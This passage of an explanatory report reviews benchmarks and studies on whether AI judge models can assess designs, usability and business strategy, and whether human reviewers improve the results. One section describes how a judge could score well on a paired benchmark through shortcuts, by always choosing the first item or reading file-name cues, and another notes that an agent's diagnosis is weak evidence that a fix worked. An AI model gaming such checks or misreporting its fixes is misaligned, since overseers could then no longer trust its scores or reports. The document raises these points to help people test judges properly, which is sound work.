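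Reviewers also differ in how strict they are, which matters when the decision is whether to approve a single design. When Zhu and colleagues asked designers to flag images that contained things unrelated to the brief, the share that each designer flagged as seriously wrong ranged from 3% to 26%. On the aesthetics panel, the same person was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria. A company with only one reviewer can't tell whether that reviewer's judgments are unusual.

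A company can reduce some of this noise by asking for direct comparisons instead of separate scores. In a study for the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, a test of judgements about art and photographs, eight experts scored images one at a time and also compared them directly. The rankings based on their scores matched their direct comparisons poorly, and the experts agreed more with each other about the best and worst images when they ranked them directly. The shop's manager would therefore do better to compare her three finalists side by side than to give each one a mark out of ten.

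### Easy pairs and close pairs

In the main part of the same benchmark, Feng, Li and colleagues gave 20 leading models 400 sets of about three images each. To succeed on a set, a model had to pick the same best and worst images as the consensus of ten experts, with the images shown in three different orders. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 26.5% of the sets, compared with 68.9% for human experts.

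Random guesses would almost never pass this test three times in a row, so 26.5% is much better than chance, but it is far below the experts' score. The images were fine art, illustrations and photographs, so the result is only weak evidence about checkout pages. But it does show that a leading commercial model can have the same difficulty with close visual comparisons as the smaller models Zhu and colleagues tested.

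More recent models have scored much higher on a different test. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose the better item in each of 250 pairs, which included posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams. Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with experts on 97.2% of pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra on 96.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 95.6%.

These scores are high mostly because the pairs were easy. The three experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, and every model got every pair right in the brand, book and technology categories. The three models scored 86% to 91% on the 80 visual pairs. They scored 73% to 83% on the 40 hardest of those, although the researchers had picked these 40 partly because models got them wrong.

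The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was tested on both these pairs and the designers' TASTE dataset. Here it agreed with the experts on 94.8% of all 250 pairs and 84% of the visual ones, but it scored only 53.9% on TASTE. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the pairs and how the experts labelled them. A small, free model can tell good work from bad, but it does little better than chance when choosing between two professional-looking designs.

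GPT-5.6 Terra scored only one percentage point higher on this test than a model that anyone can download. The leading models might do much better on close pairs, but the test is too easy to show it. The designers' TASTE dataset would be a more useful test, but nobody seems to have published scores on it for GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 or any newer model.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues also found two ways a judge could score well on a benchmark like theirs without assessing quality. In their original files, the better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the first item would have been right that often. A rule based only on telltale words in the file names scored 91.2%. They shuffled the order before testing the models, and they recommend removing such words from file names. A company that tests a judge on its own past designs should check for both problems, since designers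 tend to give files names like "final".

### Finding the flaw

A loop needs more than a winner. To revise a page, the generator has to know what is wrong with it and where.

*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge designs, using a new benchmark called AesEval-Bench. The researchers took professional designs and moved elements, changed fonts or altered colours. Such changes don't always make a design worse, so people checked which versions were flawed. The researchers then gave models three tasks for each of twelve aspects of design, such as balance, contrast and legibility.

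| Task | GPT-5's result (the best of the existing models) |
|---|---|
| Say whether the design has a flaw | 73% correct |
| Choose the flawed region from three candidates, or answer "none" | 70% correct |
| Draw a box around the flaw | 0.20 overlap with the correct box |

An overlap of 1 means the two boxes match exactly. If a model draws a box of the right size but shifts it sideways by two-thirds of its width, the overlap is 0.20. Models designed to reason at length before answering, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than GPT-5.

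Training again made a large difference. An and colleagues trained a small model on 30,000 examples that linked each kind of flaw to a particular place in the design, and its overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.22, slightly above GPT-5's. This suggests the weakness comes partly from a lack of suitable training examples, which a company could fix. But all the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date.

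*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, found a similar weakness in how models judge web pages. The researchers worked with professional designers to build tasks around 1,395 working pages, and tested 12 models. The models agreed moderately well with designers when scoring pages for qualities such as colour and layout. For the harder task, the researchers added specific flaws to a page, for example in its spacing or typography, and showed the model both versions. The model had to identify the flawed one, name the kinds of flaw, and mark every affected area without marking any others. The best model did all of this in 24.7% of cases.

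That standard is strict, since one wrong box counts as a complete failure. But the task was easier than real review in one way, because it included an undamaged copy to compare with, which a reviewer never has.

Deng and colleagues then asked the models to repair the same pages using their own diagnoses. A correct diagnosis made a successful repair more likely, but models sometimes fixed pages they had misdiagnosed and failed to fix pages they had diagnosed correctly. A sensible explanation from the shoe shop's agent is therefore poor evidence that it has fixed the problem, and the new page still has to be checked by a person or another test.

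### Does a critique lead to a better page?

How useful a critique sounds is an unreliable measure of its quality. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four judge models compared pairs of critiques of photographs, one by a person and one by a model. All four usually preferred the critiques by the two strongest models to the human ones. This was partly a preference for length, because limiting the models' critiques to 30 to 60 words lowered the judges' scores by 6 to 19 percentage points. For critiques by weaker models, the result varied by judge.

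In *UXBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested critiques more practically, by giving each one to another agent and checking whether the page improved. They built 41 working web interfaces, including booking forms, dashboards and mobile screens. Eight models served as judges. Each had to click through an interface and could not stop until it had tried enough of the controls. It then wrote a report, which a coding agent used to repair the interface. Finally, GPT-5.4 Mini scored the repaired interface from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of usability.

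The interfaces scored 3.27 on average before the repairs. Reports by GPT-5.4 led to the largest improvement, 0.22 points, and reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro to the smallest, 0.14. These gains are modest, and some of the improvement may be due to the coding agent, since the repaired pages were compared with the unrepaired ones and not with pages repaired without a report.

Six people with experience in usability or web development then rated the same repaired interfaces, without knowing which model had written each report. Their ratings showed larger improvements than the automatic scores, about 0.35 points for GPT-5.4. Both methods ranked GPT-5.4 as the best judge but ordered the other models differently. Kimi K2.5 fell from second by automatic score to sixth by human ratings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from eighth to fifth. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, but with only eight models,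 a correlation that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

The experts and the automatic scorer differed most on dashboards, charts, chatbots and mobile screens, which the experts tended to rate higher. Wang and colleagues think the scorer was less sensitive to visual coherence, polish and how clearly an interface shows what it is doing. They recommend automatic scores for broad screening and human ratings for close decisions. *FigmaEval* (November 2026), a test of agents that create interfaces in Figma, also combines the two, using blind comparisons by professional designers to check its automatic rubric scores.

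### Checks and impressions

Models do best on questions whose answers anyone could verify by looking. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked judge models which of two web pages better reproduced a page shown in a video, and compared their answers with those of five interface experts. Without a rubric, three judge models agreed with the experts 59% to 67% of the time on average, depending on whether they received the page's code, a recording of it, or both. The models also gave almost every page a high score.

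The researchers then gave the judges a list of yes-or-no questions for each page, such as whether an element was present, whether it was aligned correctly, and whether an animation started when the cursor passed over it. Average agreement rose to between 77% and 87%, and the best judge reached 96% when it had both the code and the recording. Some lists had more than 200 questions, which few human reviewers would have the patience to answer.

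However, these pages had a correct version to copy. A new checkout page has none, so somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. If the list requires every button to respond within a second and every error message to explain how to fix the error, a judge model can probably check both. But checking a list like this cannot determine whether the page feels trustworthy.

Models can also find usability problems without a reference page. In *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash recordings of 16 websites where customers design their own products, such as ties or bicycles. The model checked each site against 18 criteria in about four minutes and reported 148 problems in total. 88.5% of the problems and 98% of the suggested fixes were judged plausible by at least two of three reviewers.

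The model made many of its errors by taking a criterion too literally. For example, it criticised some sites for having no progress bar, even though they showed progress in another way. It also failed to recognise a save button that had an icon but no label. The reviewers assessed only the problems that the model reported, so the study doesn't show how many it missed.

Results from other benchmarks partly support the same division. On AesEval-Bench, GPT-5 judged correctly whether a design was flawed in 90% of cases for image quality and 84% for contrast, but only 40% for the appeal of the colours. It also did poorly on alignment, at 65%, although a script could measure alignment exactly. These figures are rough, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer can score well on an aspect where flaws are rare. In UXBench, the reports led to some of the largest gains in the feedback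 that interfaces give users, such as showing that a click has worked or that a form has rejected an entry. The smallest gains were in the flow of a task over several steps.

Besides checking rules, models can make some judgments that depend on context. *AesCanvas* (2026) tested whether models could tell if an image suited a stated purpose, and the best general models answered correctly up to 91.7% of the time. Models built to assess aesthetics scored below 30%, and on yes-or-no questions they accepted far too many images. The general models were much better at noticing that an attractive image was wrong for its purpose when the purpose was part of the question.

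## Can models tell whether a design fits an organisation's strategy?

A model is much better at judging whether an image suits its purpose when somebody states the purpose, but few companies could state their whole strategy. A strategy includes what a company has promised its customers, which customers it wants and what it would give up to get them, and much of this exists only in people's heads.

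### A checkout page that cheapens the brand

Suppose the shoe shop starts selling handmade boots at £600 a pair. The agent's best checkout page has a ten-minute countdown for how long the shop will hold the basket, a notice that 14 other people are looking at the boots, and an offer of 10% off a first order. The page is clear, quick and accessible. In a live test it sells more boots than any other variant, and a designer from outside the company might well approve it.

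The page could still be wrong for this shop, for reasons an agent would struggle to discover. The founder never discounts, because customers who paid the full price would feel cheated. Nobody has written this down, since everyone in the shop knows it. That morning, a department store agreed to stock the boots on condition that the shop doesn't undercut it. The directors also disagree about what the boots should achieve. The founder wants them to build the shop's reputation, while the sales director wants cash this year and would accept a less upmarket image in return.

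This is the strongest argument for human review. The facts that count against the page are unwritten, recent or disputed, so even a model with perfect taste would approve it. But the argument only supports review by someone who knows these facts. Many people don't, and a freelance designer or a manager who joined last week would also approve the page.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents a panel of scholars' debate on that wider question for the journal *Strategy Science*. Teppo Felin of the University of Utah argued that AI cannot do strategy because it learns what works on average across many companies, while a company gains an advantage by seeing something that others don't. He cited research by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and less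 in the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. He also cited a finding by Gius that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success.

If designs are like start-ups in this respect, an agent that keeps the pages with the highest average score will tend to discard the one that could have set the shop apart. The comparison is doubtful, though, because most checkout pages don't need to be original. The tools in Bonelli's study also predicted success from past data, whereas a current model can read a description of what makes the company different.

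How much harm a judge does by ignoring fit depends on the stage of selection. Suppose a page's value to the shop is the sum of its general quality and its fit, and that the two vary independently. If a judge measures quality perfectly but knows nothing about fit, its correlation with value is:

r = √(share of the variation in value that comes from quality)

Quality might account for 80% of the variation among the first 40 drafts, because some of them are broken. In that case r is 0.89, and the judge captures about 89% of the possible gain. Among finalists that are all well made, quality might account for only 20% of the variation. That lowers r to 0.45, so the judge captures only about 45% of the possible gain. The judge is therefore much better at making the early cuts than at choosing the final design.

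A person doesn't automatically do better at that last stage. If the manager judges only fit, and her judgement correlates with the true fit at 0.5, her r among the finalists is also 0.45. Combining her scores with the machine's in the best proportions would raise it to 0.63, because each measures something the other misses. The figures are invented, but they show that a manager who judges the right thing also has to judge it fairly accurately.

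### Fashionable answers

In March 2026, Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina published the best-known evidence that models neglect a company's circumstances in *Harvard Business Review*. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina writes that leading models almost uniformly chose the same trendy strategies, whatever the context. The researchers call this kind of advice "trendslop".

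They gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a series of either-or choices. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts the total at 15,000 simulations. The choices covered seven common tensions in management:

- exploring new ideas or exploiting existing ones
- centralising or decentralising
- the short term or the long term
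- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental change
- standing out from rivals (differentiation) or selling a standard product (commodification)
- using technology to replace workers' tasks or to help workers do them

The researchers also varied the type of company (such as a start-up or a conglomerate) and the wording of the prompt (such as an open question or a request for pros and cons). *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, reports that the models nearly always preferred differentiation, helping workers and the long term. They were clearly divided only on whether to explore or exploit. When they were allowed not to choose, the models often recommended both options.

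Rewording the question often left the preference in place, and detailed descriptions of the company reduced it only modestly. Added context shifted the recommendations by about 11%, according to the Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a marketing newsletter. The researchers blame the training text, in which words such as "differentiation" have pleasant associations and "commodification" has unpleasant ones. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in the *Strategy Science* special issue, similarly traces both the models' strengths and their weaknesses to their sensitivity to how often things appear in that text.

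However, giving the same answer every time can be sensible when the question is vague. Suppose differentiation is right for 70% of companies, and the description doesn't indicate whether this company is one of them. An adviser who always recommends differentiation will be right 70% of the time, while one who recommends it to a random 70% of companies will be right only 58% of the time. According to Rogelberg, the researchers expected varied answers if the models were using the details of each situation. That assumes the details favoured different strategies, but knowing that a company is a start-up doesn't settle whether it should compete on price.

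Without right answers, nobody can tell whether an 11% shift is far too small or about right. The study is therefore good evidence that models have strong default preferences, but weaker evidence that they ignore relevant facts. A better test would use cases where the facts clearly favour the unfashionable option, such as a discount grocer whose customers care only about price, and count how often the models recommend it.

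The defaults still matter because most of the models leaned the same way, so a company can't remove the bias by taking a majority vote among several of them. If competing shops leave the choice to agents with the same defaults, their pages may also become more alike, which is a problem for a shop that wants to look different.

The shoe shop could check its own judge in an afternoon by giving it the same three pages twice, once with a description of the boot business and once with a description of a discount chain. If the judge picks the page with the countdown clock both times, it is probably measuring general appeal rather than fit with the strategy.

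### Agreement with experts

Other research is more favourable to models. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to compare business models, which describe how a company would make money. AI had written 60 of these descriptions, and people had submitted another 60 to a competition. The AI models were given two from the same industry at a time and asked which was more likely to succeed.

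Single judgements were unreliable because a model could change its choice when the two descriptions swapped places. *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study, reports that the share of choices that stayed the same ranged from 30% for GPT-3.5 to 81% for GPT-4 Turbo, depending partly on the instructions.

Combining many judgements worked much better. Doshi and colleagues told several models to answer in different roles, such as founder or investor, and pooled their choices. The pooled scores correlated with human experts' at about 0.67 for both the AI-written ideas and the competition entries. The top choice matched the experts' in five of ten industries for the AI-written ideas and in four of ten for the competition entries. With about six ideas per industry, guessing would match in one or two. Adding more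 judgements helped more than making them more varied.

These models are now very old, and an agent could easily pool answers by asking a judge about the same two pages 50 times. But pooling would not remove a preference that nearly all models share, like those in the trendslop study.

Doshi and colleagues also measured agreement with experts, not whether the businesses later succeeded. If the experts were poor judges, a model could match them closely and still be wrong.

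### How well people predict success

Karim Lakhani of Harvard argued in the *Strategy Science* debate that AI should be compared with real experts, who are often wrong, rather than with a perfect reasoner.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well models and people predicted which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for proposed products. The projects had all started after the models' training ended and were still raising money, so neither the models nor the people could look up the results. Both worked from the same 500-word summaries, which left out the projects' names.

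The human predictors were 346 managers and three investors with business-school training. The researchers pooled the managers' choices into one ranking, while each investor ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology. The last column below shows how much money each predictor's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

| Predictor | Correlation with the real ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money captured by the top five |
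|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

(The paper elsewhere gives the best investor's accuracy on pairs as roughly 60%.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first of about 20 models, so luck probably raised its score somewhat, but most versions of GPT-5 were close behind. With only 30 projects, Gemini's lead over the best investor could also be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects with only the models. The scores were somewhat lower, but the best models from the first test were still among the strongest.

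The managers ranked the projects hardly better than chance, yet their top five raised as much money as the best models' top five. One project raised more than a third of all the money, so this column depends heavily on spotting a few winners. For a shop that has to pick one page, finding the winner matters more than ranking the losers correctly, and a crowd of ordinary managers did well on that measure, while the three investors did not.

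Company experiments also suggest that people often misjudge what will work. In Hut and Masoero's marketing tests, the new version did better only 57% of the time. Marketers presumably expected most of these changes to help, since they proposed them. But companies run tests because they are unsure, and these tests were noisy enough that some apparent failures may have been improvements.

None of this measures how well a design fits a particular organisation. Kickstarter backers choose products they want, regardless of whether making them suits the company's long-term plans. The summaries also left out any private knowledge a manager would normally use. Csaszar and colleagues note that their result may not carry over to decisions that depend on what the company itself can do, such as absorbing a business it has bought. But the study undermines the idea that experienced people have a general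 talent for foresight. If the manager judges the boot page better than a model does, it is most likely because she knows more about the shop.

### Missing information or missing judgement?

The shop could test whether that is the reason by giving the manager and the agent the same file. If they then choose equally well, the agent had lacked information, but if she still chooses better, it lacks judgement, and that needs a different remedy.

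| Why the agent picks the wrong page | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is on file, but the agent hasn't seen it | The brand guide forbids countdown clocks | Give the agent the guide |
| The fact is too recent | The department store's condition, agreed that morning | Connect the agent to contracts and messages |
| Nobody has written it down | The founder never discounts | Ask her, and record the answer |
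| The company hasn't decided | Reputation or cash this year | The directors decide |
| The agent knows all this and weighs it badly | It still prefers the clock | A better model, or a person |

Better access to documents would deal with the first two problems, and companies are likely to provide it because agents need it for other work. The third is harder because the agent has to notice that something is missing. Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University, another member of the *Strategy Science* panel, reported that language models can be surprisingly poor at this, although they are good at finding a stray fact in a long document. A new manager might see the 10% offer and ask whether the shop ever discounts. An agent may not ask unless its instructions require it to list the facts its choice depends on and check them with somebody.

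No file can settle a disagreement between the directors. James Evans of the University of Chicago argued in the same debate that good leadership depends on keeping such conflicts open, and that AI systems hide them by presenting one polished recommendation. The agent could instead show the directors one page with the best argument for reputation and another with the best argument for cash.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate judgement in *EuroExec* by putting all the necessary facts into the question. Their 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten things that a good answer should do. Two experts graded every answer without knowing which of six models had written it. An answer counted as solving the task if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for general quality and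 met at least 60% of the checklist.

Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. Experts also answered 33 of the tasks they had set themselves, and solved 92.4%.

Much of this gap comes from the way Arnal and colleagues built the test. Each task's author had to rewrite it until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts. The experts had also written the checklists for the questions they answered. Their answers met 95% of the items, compared with 62% for Fable 5. Graders scored general quality separately, giving the experts 4.33 out of 5 and Fable 5 about 4.15.

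Some of the gap is probably real, because graders preferred the expert's answer to all six models' answers in 74% of rankings. But even here, missing information is hard to rule out, because an author who remembers the real case may put something on the checklist that the question doesn't mention and a stranger would have no reason to think of.

The same study has more encouraging results for judge models. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded all the answers using the experts' forms. Its rankings agreed with an individual expert's more closely (0.47 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues discount this because the model exaggerated the differences between strong and weak answers, but only the order matters when an agent is picking a winner.

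A better reason for caution is that the six models differed widely in ability, which made their answers easier to rank than three finalists from one generator would be. Another is that the judge had a checklist that an expert had written for that particular case. It could apply those criteria about as consistently as another expert could, but this doesn't show that it could have worked them out itself.

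Findings about judgement can also go out of date quickly. Managers often reason from precedent, such as another bootmaker that lost its reputation after years of discounts. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared people with GPT-4 and concluded that people had an enduring advantage in judging which precedents really match. Within a year, Csaszar and colleagues cited research by Sen and others in which models beat people at choosing the right match from competing options.

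### Who benefits from an AI adviser

A company could also use AI to improve the manager's own thinking about strategy. *Beyond Black Boxes* tested this with 976 managers and an AI system called Aristotle. Each manager planned a profitable start-up that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years, then revised the plan. One group revised alone, another could chat with GPT-4o, and a third could chat with a simplified version of Aristotle, also built on GPT-4o. In this version, one agent passed each question to either an agent that proposed theories or an agent that coached the user. Two experts scored every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from.

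The ordinary chatbot raised the experts' scores by about a quarter of a point compared with working alone, but Aristotle did not raise them on average. Both made the managers more confident in their plans. Aristotle increased the managers' own estimates of success by 3.3 percentage points, and the chatbot increased them by 1.7.

Aristotle's effects differed between groups. Among the 184 participants with at least ten years of management experience, it raised plan quality by 0.42 points. Among the 113 with doctorates, it raised their estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points without clearly improving the plans. Of the participants with doctorates who used Aristotle, 64% asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used the ordinary chatbot. The experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate and refine their ideas.

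According to the paper's abstract, experienced managers made better plans "without confidence inflation", but in the paper's own results their confidence also rose, by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The evidence that their plans improved is also weak, because the gain only just passed the usual statistical test, in one of several subgroups, and was not clearly different from the chatbot's smaller gain in the same group.

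If the pattern is real, practical experience helps people use AI advice on strategy more than formal education does. That would support having a reviewer who knows the business. But the experiment tested how well people write plans, and choosing between finished designs may need different skills. The experiment also gives the shop a reason to distrust a reviewer's confidence, since an AI adviser can raise it without improving the work.

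The researchers also had two newer models score the plans. Averaged over 20 runs, the models' scores for the original plans had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts' scores, though the models and experts rarely gave exactly the same marks. All the judges used the same written rubric, so the models were again applying criteria that people had supplied.

### Taste, opinion and the countdown clock

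Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan argued against Felin in the *Strategy Science* debate that AI can do strategy if strategy becomes verifiable. Chess programs improve because each game has a clear result, he wrote, but strategy has no equally clear signal. He proposed creating one from standard prediction tasks, such as forecasting how a product launch will go. Until then, he would use AI where results are checkable and arrive quickly, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak.

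*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the essay that introduces the special issue and shares its title with the debate, makes a similar prediction. It arranges strategic questions by the depth of reasoning they require. For the boot shop, they might run as follows:

1. How many boots will we sell next month if nothing changes?
2. What will a countdown clock do to sales?
3. What would happen if a bootmaker copied the sales tactics of a hotel-booking site?
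4. What kind of shop could charge £600 for boots in the first place?

The essay treats how much freedom a company gives an AI system as a separate matter, which depends on measured performance and not on how the system reasons. On this view, even if an agent's reasoning about the fourth question is excellent, the shop will trust it with the second question long before the fourth, because a live test can answer the second.

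Weak feedback handicaps people too. If the founder rejects the clock, she may never find out whether it would have damaged the brand, so she can't learn much from the decision. Her 20 years in the business may have improved her judgement or only made her more confident. Where nobody can check the result, the case for letting her decide has to rest on something other than her record, such as her ownership of the shop.

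Nielsen comes close to this view when he leaves taste (picking the best alternative) to AI and opinion to people. He expects AI to master taste because so much of it is pattern matching on earlier work. He defines opinion as judgement according to our values, including what kind of product an organisation is willing to make. He leaves opinion to people even though he expects AI to surpass them within a few years at analysing how interfaces interact with organisations and cultures.

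The distinction holds for the boot page. A good enough model could predict better than the founder whether the clock will increase sales and, though this is harder, whether it will make the boots seem cheap. But more accurate predictions don't determine whether the shop should accept that image in return for more sales, because that depends on what its owners want.

The distinction is less useful for dividing up the work. The clock, like the instalment button, involves both taste and opinion, and Nielsen himself expects people to decide which of a million AI-generated versions to release.

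He also wants teams to write their opinions into the instructions that agents follow. Once the founder has written "no countdown clocks, no discounts, and nothing that hurries the customer", a judge model can reject the page without her, applying her opinion as DeepSeek applied the experts' checklists. A model trained on her past approvals might also predict her view of a page that the rules don't cover. Opinion in Nielsen's sense therefore gives people a lasting reason to set and revise the criteria, but not necessarily to inspect each result.

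The best argument for still looking at results is that people can't write down all their opinions in advance. Nielsen himself calls a prompt a rough first attempt to express what someone wants, because it leaves out trade-offs and the failures they would find unacceptable. Mari Sako of the University of Oxford, another member of the panel, argued that strategy begins with deciding what the problem is. The founder may not know that she objects to hurrying customers until she sees the clock, and the directors may not discover that they disagree about the boots until they have to choose between two pages.

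A review step can bring out such opinions, and the agent doesn't have to guess the ones the founder records. She might find most of them by looking at a few varied pages, without approving every page. New opinions would arise whenever the shop entered a new market, changed owners or faced a new rival.

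## Does a human reviewer make the result better?

Looking at a few varied pages may teach the founder what she wants, but she also needs to know whether her review improves the page customers get. The direct test is to compare the pages published after her review with those the agent would have published alone. Few experiments do this for designs, so much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as spotting fake reviews, diagnosing patients and writing business memos.

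### Nielsen's case against the reviewer

Nielsen's claim that people often add negative value depends on a distinction between agency and judgment. Agency is deciding what to do, such as which video to make, and judgment is deciding how to do it and whether the result is good. Nielsen wants people to keep agency but increasingly give up judgment, because a person who is worse than the AI at a task tends to lower the quality of the result.

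Most of his evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. In a study he cites, doctors diagnosed about 76% of difficult medical cases correctly with or without a chatbot, while the chatbot alone diagnosed over 92% correctly. He sees the same pattern in chess, where grandmasters now do worse if they overrule the program.

He also describes a "trough of mediocrity". Once AI passes the average professional, most competent people make its work worse, although the very best may still improve it. Many reviewers who make the work worse won't know it, because people tend to overrate their own skill.

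But Nielsen made an exception for creative work. In November 2025 he wrote that it still benefited from human involvement, and that his own videos were better when he helped make them. He expected the exception to shrink as AI improved. His evidence about design therefore doesn't fully support his slogan about removing people from the loop.

### What 106 experiments found

The broadest evidence predates current models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, AI, and the two together performed. The paper tested for human–AI synergy, which means that people and AI together outperform whichever does better alone.

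On average, people and AI working together scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.39 to −0.07). They scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. So AI usually improved people's work, but an organisation would on average have done better to give the task to whichever of the two was stronger.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the teams because it sets their single score against the higher of two noisy scores, which tends to be inflated by luck. That could account for part of the shortfall, but it can't explain why the result depended so much on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone, and when the AI outperformed people, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone.

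In one set of experiments, people and an AI working together were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Both tasks used the same interface.

In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. The shoe shop's manager is probably better than the AI at judging whether a page suits the shop, but worse at checking 200 yes-or-no items. If she reviews both, she may make the page suit the shop better but do worse on the checked items.

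### Combining two opinions

A human reviewer can know something useful and still make the result worse. Suppose a judge model's scores correlate at 0.6 with the true quality of the finalists, the manager's correlate at 0.5, and the two make independent errors. By the formula for the value of a judge, the model alone captures 60% of the possible gain and the manager alone 50%. If the shop puts their scores on the same scale and averages them, the average correlates at 0.68, which is better than either alone. But if the manager looks at the model's ranking and then picks her own favourite, the shop gets 50% of the gain, less than if it had used the model alone.

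In practice, radiologists seem to be bad at combining an AI tool's opinion with their own. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Alex Moehring and collaborators' study of hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those who had it did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave the tool too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that the tool's opinion was often based on the same information as their own, so they counted some of it twice.

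The manager could make the same mistake. If she likes a page for its photographs, and the judge model gave it a high score for the same reason, the score adds little to her own judgment. She would do better to score the three finalists before seeing the agent's ranking, and to concentrate on information the agent can't access.

Showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons made no reliable difference in the pooled experiments. A possible explanation, from a reanalysis of the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, is that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions had turned out. Synergy was somewhat higher when participants got this feedback. It was positive in experiments that gave both explanations and feedback, and negative in those that gave explanations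 without feedback. These comparisons are between different studies, so the feedback may not have caused the differences.

If it is, design review has a problem, because a page the manager rejects never goes live and she doesn't learn whether she was right.

### Making a design and approving one

The pooled experiments offer weaker evidence that collaboration helps creative work than some summaries suggest. On tasks in which people created something open-ended, humans and AI together scored an average of 0.19 standard deviations higher than the better of the two working alone. But only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain is not reliably different from zero. Decision tasks showed an average loss of 0.27 standard deviations, and the difference between the two kinds of task is reliable. The evidence that collaboration does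 less harm in creative work than in decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves creative work.

MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the university's announcement of the research, is more positive. It says that in many creative tasks, humans and AI together often did better than either alone. Its examples include summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat, which have little in common with designing a checkout page.

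Even a solid gain in creation tasks might not carry over to review. Vaccaro and colleagues define a decision task as a choice from a finite set of options. Making a page is creation, but approving it, rejecting it or picking one of three finalists is a decision. Review therefore resembles the tasks in which combinations of humans and AI did worse.

Their explanation for the difference also supports separating the two. They suspect that creation tasks go better because the work divides naturally between a person, who supplies the idea, and the AI, which fills in the routine parts. In a typical review, though, the person and the judge model assess the same page for the same qualities. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to be evidence of a gain.

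### Consultants with thirteen models

A more recent experiment seems to support Nielsen directly. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. Some worked alone, and the rest used one of 13 AI models through a chatbot. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included writing a memo on an A/B test of four checkout pages, choosing between three steel suppliers, and planning how to handle a viral complaint about a skin cream.

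Professionals with more than five years' experience in the field graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable piece of work and another $15 if it got at least a 5.

On the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people averaged 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. Merali also collected answers to the same tasks from the models alone. The weakest models averaged about 3.3 to 3.7, and the best more than 6. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a rise of about half a grade.

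Work by people using the models averaged roughly 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. People apparently improved on what the weak models produced, but those with the strongest models handed in work more than a grade and a half below what the model produced alone.

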